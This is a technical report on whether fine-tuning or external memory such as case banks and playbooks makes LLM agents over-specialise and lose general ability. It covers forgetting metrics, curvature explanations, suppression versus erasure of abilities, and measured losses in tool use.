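# Fine-tuning versus external memory for LLM agents: over-specialisation and loss of general ability

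## What is the difference between changing an agent's weights and giving it a memory?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, that are set during training. The context is everything the model takes as input when it produces the next piece, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that a user or program has added. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the context is lost when the conversation ends unless a program around the model saves some of it and supplies it again later.

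An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads its context and chooses an action, often a call to a tool such as a search engine or a database. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model reads again. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes one turn of this loop with two equations. With the operations written out as words, they are:

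action = π_θ(input, read(M, input), goals)

new M = write(M, input, action, feedback, reward)

The symbol π_θ stands for the model with weights θ, and M stands for a memory, meaning a store of text or records that outlasts the conversation. An agent can keep what it has learned in θ or in M. Changing θ can alter the model's response to any input, while changing M alters only what the model reads. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) formalises this by having memory affect behaviour through a retrieval term in the input while θ stays fixed.

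Both methods start from a base model, the general-purpose model before adaptation. Fine-tuning trains this model further, which changes its weights. Non-parametric memory leaves the weights unchanged and adds stored text to the context when the agent needs it.

### One refund agent, adapted five ways

Airline customer service is a common test for agents. In *τ-Bench*, which has a retail and an airline domain, the agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and must follow a written company policy. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the airline tools in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. With them, the agent can look up a reservation, cancel it, send the customer a certificate or hand the case to a human. Suppose the policy forbids cancelling a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking, but the base model keeps cancelling and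 refunding these tickets when customers plead.

With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the airline collects transcripts in which an agent checks the booking time and politely refuses, and trains the model to reproduce the agent's replies. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower −Σ log p_θ(next token | everything before it), summed over the tokens (word pieces) of those replies, which makes the replies more probable. The airline could then delete the transcripts, because the 24-hour rule is now spread across many weights, and no single weight holds it.

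Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score attempts, but it doesn't need example transcripts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes a version of the airline task, has a score that could be used for this. An attempt succeeds if the reservations database ends in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced, and if the agent has told the customer every fact the case requires. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL method, the agent tries the same request several times, and each attempt gets an advantage: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five attempts succeed, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each success gets +1.22 and each failure −0.82. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every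 attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that group. The model also learns nothing from conduct that the reward leaves out. In *AppSci-Bench*, for example, a language model judges policy compliance, but that judgement has zero weight in the score.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers training changes, and it works with either SFT or RL. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072, less than one per cent. The airline can store this addition as a separate file and remove it to get the base model back. But while the addition is attached, it affects every computation, whether or not the customer is asking about a refund.

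Retrieving past cases leaves the model's weights unchanged. After each conversation, a program saves a record in a case bank, describing the situation, the actions taken and how they turned out. When a new customer asks for a refund, a search component called a retriever finds the most similar records and pastes them into the model's context. The lesson is stored in readable records, and it reaches the model only if the retriever finds them.

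A playbook is a document of lessons that the agent reads before each task and updates over time. The refund agent might add the line "check the booking time before discussing a basic economy refund". In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), a model compares several attempts at the same problem, describes in words why some did better, and then adds, deletes or modifies entries in a library of lessons. The method takes its comparison within a group from GRPO, an RL algorithm, but uses the result to edit the library instead of adjusting the weights.

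Du's survey describes what such stores hold in terms from psychology, using the example of a customer-support agent that handles returns. Each return request is an episodic memory, a rule the agent distils from hundreds of requests is a semantic memory, and a stored script for processing a return is a procedural memory. A case bank holds mostly episodes, while a playbook holds mostly rules and procedures.

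Where a lesson is stored matters most when it has to change. If the airline extends its limit to 48 hours, an employee can find the line in the playbook and correct it. Correcting the weights takes more training and a check that nothing else changed. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, calls memories stored in weights "difficult to audit and delete". However, the model may not act on written lessons. *ExpHarness* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents with fixed weights, acknowledges that models do not consistently act on instructions in a prompt.

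### The case against changing the weights

Many recent papers argue from this contrast that weight updates are expensive, tie the model to its training task and erode its other abilities, and that an external memory avoids all of these problems. This report examines whether that is true.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* makes the fullest case against fine-tuning. It objects that fine-tuning is computationally expensive, generalises poorly across domains and overfits when training examples are few, and that the expense pushes developers towards small models. It says that keeping the weights frozen "fully preserves the generalization power" of the model. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) argues that an agent which learned continuously through its weights would need updates too frequent to be practical. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) says that training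 agents directly causes weak generalisation across tasks and catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier ability caused by later learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that continual fine-tuning lacks a reliable way to roll back errors. *Memento-Skills* (2026) advertises "zero retraining cost" for learning after deployment through a library of skills.

Over-specialisation and forgetting are different faults, and the refund agent can have one without the other. It over-specialises if it masters this airline's refunds but does no better, or does worse, when a hotel uses it for cancellations. It forgets if it could write a correct database query before the training and no longer can. Language models can lose more than skills. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists degraded general capabilities and reasoning, misalignment and compromised safety among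 the forms of this loss.

A system that learns must be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones, and a single set of weights has to do both. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) traces this difficulty to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 on neural networks that learned tasks in sequence, where weights tuned for a new task overwrote those that had solved the old one. Freezing the weights prevents overwriting but also prevents the network from learning. An external store can add a new entry without displacing an old one, but this may only move the problem. An old record can remain in the store but rank so low in retrieval that the agent never sees it again, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting.

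The case against fine-tuning rests on less measurement than its frequent repetition suggests. In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn of catastrophic forgetting and cite earlier work for it, but their experiments compare scores on research and question-answering tasks and do not test what a trained agent has lost. In *MeMo*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) include a table that lists retrieval as free of catastrophic forgetting and fine-tuning as prone to it, but their main experiments measure accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, not forgetting. The entry for retrieval follows from the fact that retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, but it does not establish how the whole agent behaves once retrieved text fills its context. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning "often costly, inflexible,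 and opaque", but they compare their memory with an unaided model and with retrieval of labelled examples, and include no fine-tuned model among their main baselines.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports a striking drop in web-search performance after fine-tuning on mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 31.9 per cent on a web-search benchmark before any fine-tuning, while ReTool, the same model after RL on mathematics with a code tool, scored 18.3. The rest of the comparison is weaker evidence. The paper treats a different model, trained for web search, as narrow because it scored 43.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, against ReTool's 67.0. But that model's own base scored only 29.1 elsewhere in the paper, admittedly with extended reasoning switched off, so there is no sign that web training damaged its mathematics. The frozen agent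 that leads in both domains is a much larger model, and it reads lessons from mathematics when it does mathematics and lessons from web search when it searches. It was not tested on web search with the mathematics lessons, which would be the equivalent of testing ReTool on web search.

Some papers report weaknesses in both approaches. According to *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning often fails to carry over to new tasks, while retrieved experience often does worse than supervised training. *M-Plan* (2026) criticises training for the computation and data preparation it requires, but also finds that memory methods often have difficulty extracting knowledge that transfers.

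### Where the line runs

The two approaches overlap, since some memory systems also train a model. In one variant of Zhou and colleagues' system, the language model is frozen but a small neural network learns from experience which cases to retrieve. *ExpHarness* also trains its retrieval helper and acknowledges the extra training this requires. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* trains a lightweight second model to write guidance for a frozen main one, and Quek and colleagues train a separate "memory model" that the main model queries. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) even uses the term "memory" for a LoRA addition to the agent's own weights, which the agent updates while it works.

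Since the word "memory" covers so much, a more useful test is whether the weights of the base model change.

| Method | What the adaptation changes | Base model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| SFT or RL on the full model | All the weights | Change |
| LoRA fine-tuning | A small addition to the weights | Change, though the addition can be removed |
| LoRA updated during a run (*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*) | The same kind of addition, while the agent works | Change |
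| Case bank with a trained retriever (Zhou and colleagues) | Stored cases and a small selection network | Fixed |
| Separate guidance or memory model (*Beyond Experience Retrieval*; Quek and colleagues) | The weights of a second model | Fixed |
| Case bank or playbook with no trained parts | Stored text | Fixed |

On this test, LoRA counts as fine-tuning because, although it leaves the original weights intact, the agent computes with the sum of those weights and LoRA's learned update. A trained retriever counts as memory because the base model behaves as before once the retriever is switched off. The test identifies where a method can damage the base model, but little else. The retriever still has to be trained, and it can itself over-specialise.

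### Measuring what an agent keeps and loses

Measuring whether an adaptation causes forgetting requires scores from before and after it. The standard way to record them comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). A system learns T tasks one after another and is tested on all of them after each stage. R(i, j) is its score on task j after stage i. For language models, it makes sense to add a row R(0, j) for the base model. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato worked with small image classifiers and used a randomly initialised network as their starting point.

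Suppose the airline trains its agent first on refunds, then on rebooking, then on baggage claims, with these invented success rates in per cent:

| | Task 1: refunds | Task 2: rebooking | Task 3: baggage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| After stage 1 | 70 | 41 | 33 |
| After stage 2 | 62 | 60 | 32 |
| After stage 3 | 55 | 50 | 65 |

Backward transfer is the average change on earlier tasks between the moment the agent learned them and the end of the sequence:

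BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

Refunds fall from 70 to 55 and rebooking from 60 to 50, so backward transfer is (−15 − 10) / 2 = −12.5. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the average change that earlier learning brings to tasks the agent has not yet trained on:

FWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)], for j = 2 to T

Here rebooking rises from 35 to 41 and baggage from 30 to 32, each before its own stage begins, which gives (6 + 2) / 2 = +4. A value near or below zero is a sign of over-specialisation, because training on one task has not improved the others. The agent still ends above the base model on all three tasks despite its negative backward transfer, so it has lost only part of what it gained in training.

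Not every paper computes these quantities the same way. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malicious code analysis, averages over every pair of an earlier and a later task, and does not subtract a starting score from forward transfer. Applied to the table above, its formulas give −11 and 35.3, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's give −12.5 and +4. Readers cannot safely compare numbers between papers without checking the definitions.

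Both formulas have a larger gap for this question, because the table has columns only for tasks in the training sequence. If the refund agent gets worse at arithmetic, following formatting instructions or refusing dangerous requests, no entry changes. Many agents are also adapted only once. With T = 1 there is no earlier task, so the formula divides by zero and backward transfer is undefined, however much the model has lost.

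Measuring general behaviour therefore requires tests that belong to none of the tasks, run on both the base model and the adapted agent. *TRACE* (2023), a benchmark for language models that learn tasks in sequence, reports the differences in general ability, instruction-following and response safety. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this kind of check to a 7-billion-parameter chat model and found that general abilities often declined after the sequence, under several training methods. The same tests work for an agent with a memory, with the contents of the store after stage i taking the place of the weights. The store has to stay attached during the tests, because without it the agent is just the base model and its score cannot change.

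## Why does training on one task change behaviour on others?

Many of the weights that help the airline's agent refuse a refund also help it write a database query or add up a bill, so a change that makes the refusal more likely alters those computations too. Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss only on the replies in the airline's transcripts, so the loss doesn't rise if the model gets worse at database queries. Similarly, an RL reward that checks only the reservations database doesn't fall if the model gets worse at unrelated tasks. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) attributes forgetting partly to the lack of a term in the fine-tuning objective that protects unrelated abilities. The damage to those abilities then depends on where training happens to move the weights.

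### Steep and flat directions

Let L(θ) be the model's loss on an old task, such as writing database queries, and suppose that refund training moves the weights from θ to θ + d. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the old task's new loss:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g'd + ½ d'Hd

The vector g holds the slope of the old loss with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The prime turns a column vector into a row so that it can be multiplied by what follows. If the weights were at a minimum of the old loss, g is zero and the middle term vanishes, so the old loss rises by about ½ d'Hd.

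Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its loss on the old task is ½(100a² + b²), which has its minimum at a = b = 0. The second derivative is 100 along a and 1 along b. From the minimum, a step of 0.1 along a raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same step along b raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005, a hundredth as much, and one midway between the two axes raises it by about 0.25. Two fine-tuned models can therefore be equally far from their base model but have forgotten very different amounts.

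The new task chooses the direction. In Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, a proposition covers one step of gradient descent on the new task. If the step size is η and the new task's gradient is g_new, the old loss rises by (η²/2) g_new'Hg_new, plus smaller terms. The improvement on the new task is proportional to η, so for a small enough step the harm is much smaller than the gain, but it builds up as further steps go the same way. (Yu and colleagues extend the argument to agents that rewrite their stored skills and memories, although text has no second derivatives.)

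*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version, in which the damage is at most half the largest eigenvalue of H (100 in the example) times the squared length of the step. An update to a network with billions of weights rarely lines up with the single steepest direction, so the actual damage is usually well below this limit. Mirzadeh and colleagues also warn that the whole approximation can be "arbitrarily bad" for a large step.

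The derivation holds only if the model starts at the minimum of the old task's loss. A base model trained on general text is unlikely to be exactly at the minimum for any single ability, such as database queries. The term g'd then remains, and for small steps it outweighs the curvature term. It can also be negative, and then refund training improves the old task. Such improvements are common in practice. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models separately on each of seven tasks and tested every fine-tuned model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three points and 30 fell by at least three.

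The derivation also assumes that the step is small, and Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how small it must be in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code, took the actual update d from each run, and compared the predicted loss on pretraining text with the measured loss. The formula was close at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates it increasingly overestimated the loss, so it gave only a rough upper bound. They also changed the curvature by pretraining with a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. Among models that had learned the code equally well, the loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with the standard one. The curvature along the fine-tuning direction was also lower, which is consistent with the account. At one billion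 parameters, the method reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after training on mathematics but gave no improvement after training on music data.

Local measurements are also limited because they may not hold for larger weight changes. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) slightly changed the weights of language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and recorded how far each change shifted the model's preference for the correct answer on 64 facts. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new small changes almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. The linear model does not use the curvature formula, but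 that formula is also local, and a whole fine-tuning run can easily move the weights outside the region where it holds.

The two-weight example also predicts that the damage raising the old loss most is the quickest to repair once old-task data returns. Suppose refund training has left both a and b at 0.1, and the airline now takes one gradient step on the old task with a learning rate of 0.01. The slope along a is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so a falls to zero. The slope along b is only 0.1, so b falls to 0.099. The old loss drops from 0.505 to about 0.005. Fast relearning therefore does not by itself prove that an ability had survived intact. However, the curvature account gives no reason to expect the ability to return when only the prompt changes.

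### A wrong guess about the task

Nobody tells a language model which task it faces. It has to work out from the context whether to translate a sentence, answer it or continue it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that fine-tuning biases this guess towards the tasks in the training data. The idea splits the model's behaviour into two factors:

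P(output | input) = Σ P(output | input, task) × P(task | input), summed over the possible tasks

Suppose someone asks the refund agent for a database query. Using invented numbers, say the base model gives a probability of 0.95 to "this is a query-writing task", and writes a correct query 90 per cent of the time when it makes that guess and never when it doesn't. It then succeeds on 85.5 per cent of requests. Refund training could reduce success to about 9 per cent in two ways, and the benchmark score would be the same for both. It could suppress the ability by cutting the probability to 0.10 while leaving the skill intact. Or it could largely erase the ability by cutting the skill from 90 to about 9.5 per cent while the model still recognises the task as often as before.

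If fine-tuning suppresses an ability rather than erasing it, the ability should return when the prompt makes the right task easier to recognise, with no change to the weights. Kotha and co-authors tested this by making requests look less like the fine-tuning data while still calling for the same ability, for instance by translating them from English into another language, and recovered some of the lost abilities.

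Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, thought the direct evidence for the hypothesis was limited to synthetic data and small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. They gave models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, which had learned several language tasks in sequence, the opening words of a correct explanation to see whether they could finish it. The models often could, but to recover fully on two inference tasks, the largest needed the first 40 per cent of the explanation and the smallest needed 80 per cent. The researchers also found that anything beyond the first 20 per cent may give away part of the answer.

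Their second test added strings of meaningless characters to questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. For each question, a search program looked for a suffix that would restore the right answer, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. But the program optimised each suffix separately, using the known answer or the start of a good explanation as its target. A search with that much freedom may produce answers that the model could not give in response to any prompt a user would write.

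Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied forgetting by changing function vectors inside the network. A function vector summarises the internal activity that specifies which task the model should perform. They computed it from the ten attention heads, components that move information between words, with the largest causal effect on the answer. After training a model on a sequence of tasks, they added the base model's vector for an older test, which raised scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, by 7.3 points on average in one set of runs. Subtracting the vector of the newly trained task also helped, in one case raising the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions mask old ones without overwriting them. However, the recovery was partial, and they reported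 the best result from five candidate layers.

One of Jiang and colleagues' own findings fits the account badly. Worked examples in the prompt ought to make the task easier to identify, so a model that only misidentifies the task should lose less performance when it has them. But a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on classification tasks lost more, with its HellaSwag score falling from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. Jiang and colleagues reply that training had distorted how the model infers a task from examples. That is possible, but learning from examples is itself an ability, so their explanation implies that training damaged it.

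The clearest evidence for suppression comes from testing a model on facts it could not have relearned during retraining. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 10 per cent. To see what remained, they briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original data and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on that other half returned to nearly 100 per cent for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent for those taken at the end of training. The retraining half did not contain the answers to the other half, so those facts must still have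 been in the weights.

It also suggests that the two accounts can describe the same event. If one steep direction in the weights controls how the model answers a certain kind of question, a short step along it could ruin all of those answers at once, and reversing that step could restore them.

### When every example looks alike

Uniform training data makes such a shared step more likely. Each refund transcript has its own names and dates, but all of them may open with the same tool call and end with the same kind of polite refusal. Suppose the weight update from each of 1,000 transcripts has a common part and an individual part of equal size, and the individual parts point in unrelated directions. Averaging the updates preserves the common part, but the individual parts mostly cancel, leaving about 3 per cent of the size of a single one (1/√1,000). The model therefore learns the general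 pattern of the replies long before it learns what distinguishes one case from another, and it may apply that pattern to tasks it does not suit.

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) reports an early example. After 500 steps of training on a task whose answers are all "True" or "False", a model gave one of those two answers more than 99 per cent of the time when prompted to translate English to German with one worked example.

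Narrowing of this kind can make benchmarks overstate forgetting, because many of them mark any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), models that learned grade-school mathematics while deliberately unlearning another dataset often stopped producing multiple-choice letters, and their scores on unrelated multiple-choice tests dropped. The deliberate unlearning makes this a more extreme case than ordinary fine-tuning. If only the format has narrowed, more lenient marking or a few examples in the old format should recover most of the score. Lenient marking would not help with the translation prompt, because the model wrote no German to mark.

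How strongly fine-tuning ties a model to the training format depends on the base model. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned both finished models and intermediate pretraining checkpoints, and found that matching the training format mattered a great deal for early checkpoints. Later checkpoints could still follow instructions even after fine-tuning on data that contained none. Results from small or lightly trained models may therefore overstate the problem for current agents.

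A fixed set of tools plausibly narrows an agent in the same way. If every transcript calls the same cancellation function, a model that has memorised the function's name achieves the same training loss as one that reads the tool descriptions. The two behave differently only when a hotel supplies a tool with another name. Training data without any tools can suppress tool use altogether. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the theorem prover Goedel-Prover-V2, which largely regained the ability from 100 examples.

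Repeated passes over the same data make the model more confident in what it has already learned. When it gives the right next token a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is −log 0.9 = 0.105. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.010, so training keeps raising it even though the agent's visible behaviour hardly changes, and the probability of other tokens falls. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, observed this with small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that used only half of its rules. The loss on text built from the missing rules kept rising long after the models had almost stopped producing such text. The training text was always fresh, so this effect does not require repetition. Repetition adds over-fitting, in which loss on the training examples falls while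 loss on unseen examples rises. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) distinguishes over-fitting from format narrowing, which often starts early and may leave deeper knowledge unharmed.

### Fast suppression and slow erosion

Recent work on the internals of fine-tuned models suggests that suppression and erasure both happen, at different speeds. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people. Answers, such as home cities, came from one list for group A and another for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in the training data, and much later slowly declined again.

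The collapse happened because all the new facts pushed the network's internal states in one common direction, towards answers from B's list, so the model gave those answers to questions about A. These networks also rescale each internal state to a fixed size, so a large common part shrinks the part that identifies an individual fact. The shift helps at first, while the model still gets the new facts wrong. Once the model has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them too, and further training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

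They found the same sequence in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never came back during training. The type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the common direction stayed useful and training did not reverse it. The old facts were mostly still in the model, since removing the largest single component of each weight matrix's update restored most of them, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that suppression can last because the regularity that helps a model generalise to new facts can also keep the old ones hidden.

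Luo and colleagues took a model that had learned both English and French and continued training it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French sentences degraded more slowly, staying largely intact until about step 100. When they reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but when they waited longer, it relearned French much less well.

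They explain the delay by the missing term in the loss. Suppression follows a consistent gradient, so after t steps at learning rate η the weights have moved a distance proportional to η × t. Nothing in the English data either damages or protects the representation of French, so the weights that support it drift randomly with the noise in each training batch and move a distance proportional only to η × √t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to erasure, and the measured times in the artificial grammar experiments followed this pattern. In two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they found a similar gap between the two processes only in some cases.

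Abro and Tahir's repair method is consistent with this explanation of accumulated noise. They split the update to each weight matrix into components, kept the few largest and discarded the rest as noise. Across their 14 fine-tuned models, this recovered about 81 per cent of the accuracy lost on benchmarks where performance had fallen, and the models kept 97 per cent of their accuracy on the new task. Palit and colleagues did nearly the opposite to recover lost facts, removing the largest component and keeping the others. The two results are compatible if the large components contain the shared shift and the small ones contain the drift, but the two groups worked with different models and tasks.

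Neither repair shows that a fine-tuned model could still access the ability without help from the base model. Both methods use the base model's weights to compute the fine-tuning update, and then undo part of it. Restoring the weights that held an ability would bring it back even if fine-tuning had fully erased it. Zheng and colleagues' results on held-out facts are better evidence that an ability survives fine-tuning, because their retraining did not use the old weights.

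The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares SFT and RL on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions. It measures how far each method degrades the model's circuits, the groups of attention heads that carry out a computation together. The model learned the task faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT disrupted more circuits and caused more forgetting. Because learning was slower with RL, part of its advantage may come simply from having changed the model less.

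## How much general ability do fine-tuned agents lose?

During training, Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, lost nearly all of its ability to call tools. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, on 1.79 million formal-mathematics examples, then trained it with RL on Lean problems alone. On miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, the share that the model could prove within 32 attempts rose from 14.3 per cent to 84.0 per cent after SFT and 87.7 per cent after RL.

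Chung and colleagues tested the same models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a model must choose a function, such as a weather lookup or a database query, and fill in its arguments. Some BFCL requests match none of the functions on offer, and the right response is then to make no call. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Correct calls | Correctly makes no call |
|---|---|---|
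| Qwen3-32B, the base model | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| After SFT | 4.6 | 95.8 |
| After SFT and RL | 18.1 | 91.3 |
| SFT model plus 100 tool-use traces | 83.8 | 21.7 |
| SFT model plus 18,000 tool-use traces | 80.2 | 49.2 |
| RL model plus 100 tool-use traces | 85.8 | 21.7 |

The model lost tool-use ability during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and RL on Lean alone restored a little of it. The high score after SFT on items where the model should make no call doesn't reflect good judgement, since a model that never calls a tool gets every such item right.

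Chung and colleagues then trained the damaged models on traces in which an agent searches a library of Lean theorems before writing a proof. A hundred traces restored most of the BFCL score, although none involved weather, files or databases. Adding 17,900 more brought no further improvement, whereas a model learning a new skill would normally keep improving with more data. Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematical training had suppressed the models' ability to use tools without erasing it.

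Some details of the experiment make the recovery less surprising. The model went through the 100 traces 128 times, for a total of about 50 weight updates. Qwen3-32B wrote the tool-calling part of every trace, so the prover was copying the behaviour of its own base model. Chung and colleagues contrast the XML-style calls in the traces with the JSON calls in BFCL, but the trace they print has a JSON object inside XML tags, so the formats are more alike than this contrast suggests. The experiment didn't include a model that had never been able to call tools, but 100 theorem searches could hardly have taught a model to fill in the arguments of a weather function, so suppression remains the best explanation for that part of the loss.

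Retraining restored the model's ability to call tools, but not its judgement about when to call them. Every training trace contained a call, and the retrained model made one in most cases where it should have made none. With 120,000 traces, its score for correctly making no call reached 67.1, still below the base model's 80.0. A refund agent repaired this way might cancel a reservation when the customer had only asked about it. Blending the prover's weights with the base model's worked no better, because tool calling recovered only as success on Lean proofs fell.

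### Losses from smaller training sets

Most agent training uses thousands of examples, not millions, and the losses are usually smaller. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a public tool-use dataset. Its score on BFCL, a tool-use test, rose from 60.5 to 61.4, while its average on three general tests fell from 81.1 to 74.8, which is a poor trade. It lost 2.6 points on MMLU (knowledge, tested with exam questions), 3.2 on IFEval (instruction-following) and 13.0 on a Chinese language-understanding test. Larger gains do not always bring larger losses. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, its mathematics average rose by 22.7 points and its general average fell by only 3.2.

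Those two models had already been through instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not. They built GAIS, a dataset in which a simulated customer talks to an assistant that uses tools adapted from real software, and compared it with three older datasets, using 7,000 samples from each. Most of the datasets raised scores on three reasoning tests: HellaSwag, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). Every dataset lowered scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which depend more on knowledge. GAIS did best of the four on all five tests. The paper's discussion gives the direction of these changes but not their size. The base model may have gained on reasoning tests partly by learning to set out an answer,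 which would not help it with facts it could no longer recall.

Shi and colleagues give figures only for agent tasks, and these show a different kind of loss. The table lists the average number of conversational turns in each dataset and the trained model's percentage scores on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks and the retail part of τ²-bench.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B-Base | Turns per sample | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
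|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ToolACE | 1.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron | 2.3 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| GAIS | 4.0 | 37.0 | 46.5 |
| None (official instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B) | – | 37.0 | 38.6 |

Training on tool calls can even make a model much worse at using tools. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the official Qwen3-8B on ToolACE, whose samples rarely go beyond a single turn, its multi-turn score fell from 37.0 to 4.0. Several of their other results at this size are identical for the raw and the instruction-tuned model, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures may be unreliable. In the 14-billion-parameter results, which don't have this problem, training on Nemotron data also lowered the official model's multi-turn score, from 47.0 to 42.5, while training on GAIS data left it at 47.0.

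Fine-tuned models that aren't agents can lose far more. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular published models for mathematics or coding, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals in English. General scores fell by 33.2 points on average. Two tests of the nutrition models account for much of that. In one, the models were asked about a meal in another language and replied in that language 1.9 per cent of the time, down from 77.3 per cent before training. In the other, the input had nothing to do with food, but they usually gave nutritional values anyway. Without those two tests, the average loss is 23.7 points. The coding models, for example, fell from 95.9 to 62.2 on a test of conversational question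 answering.

### What reinforcement learning carries over

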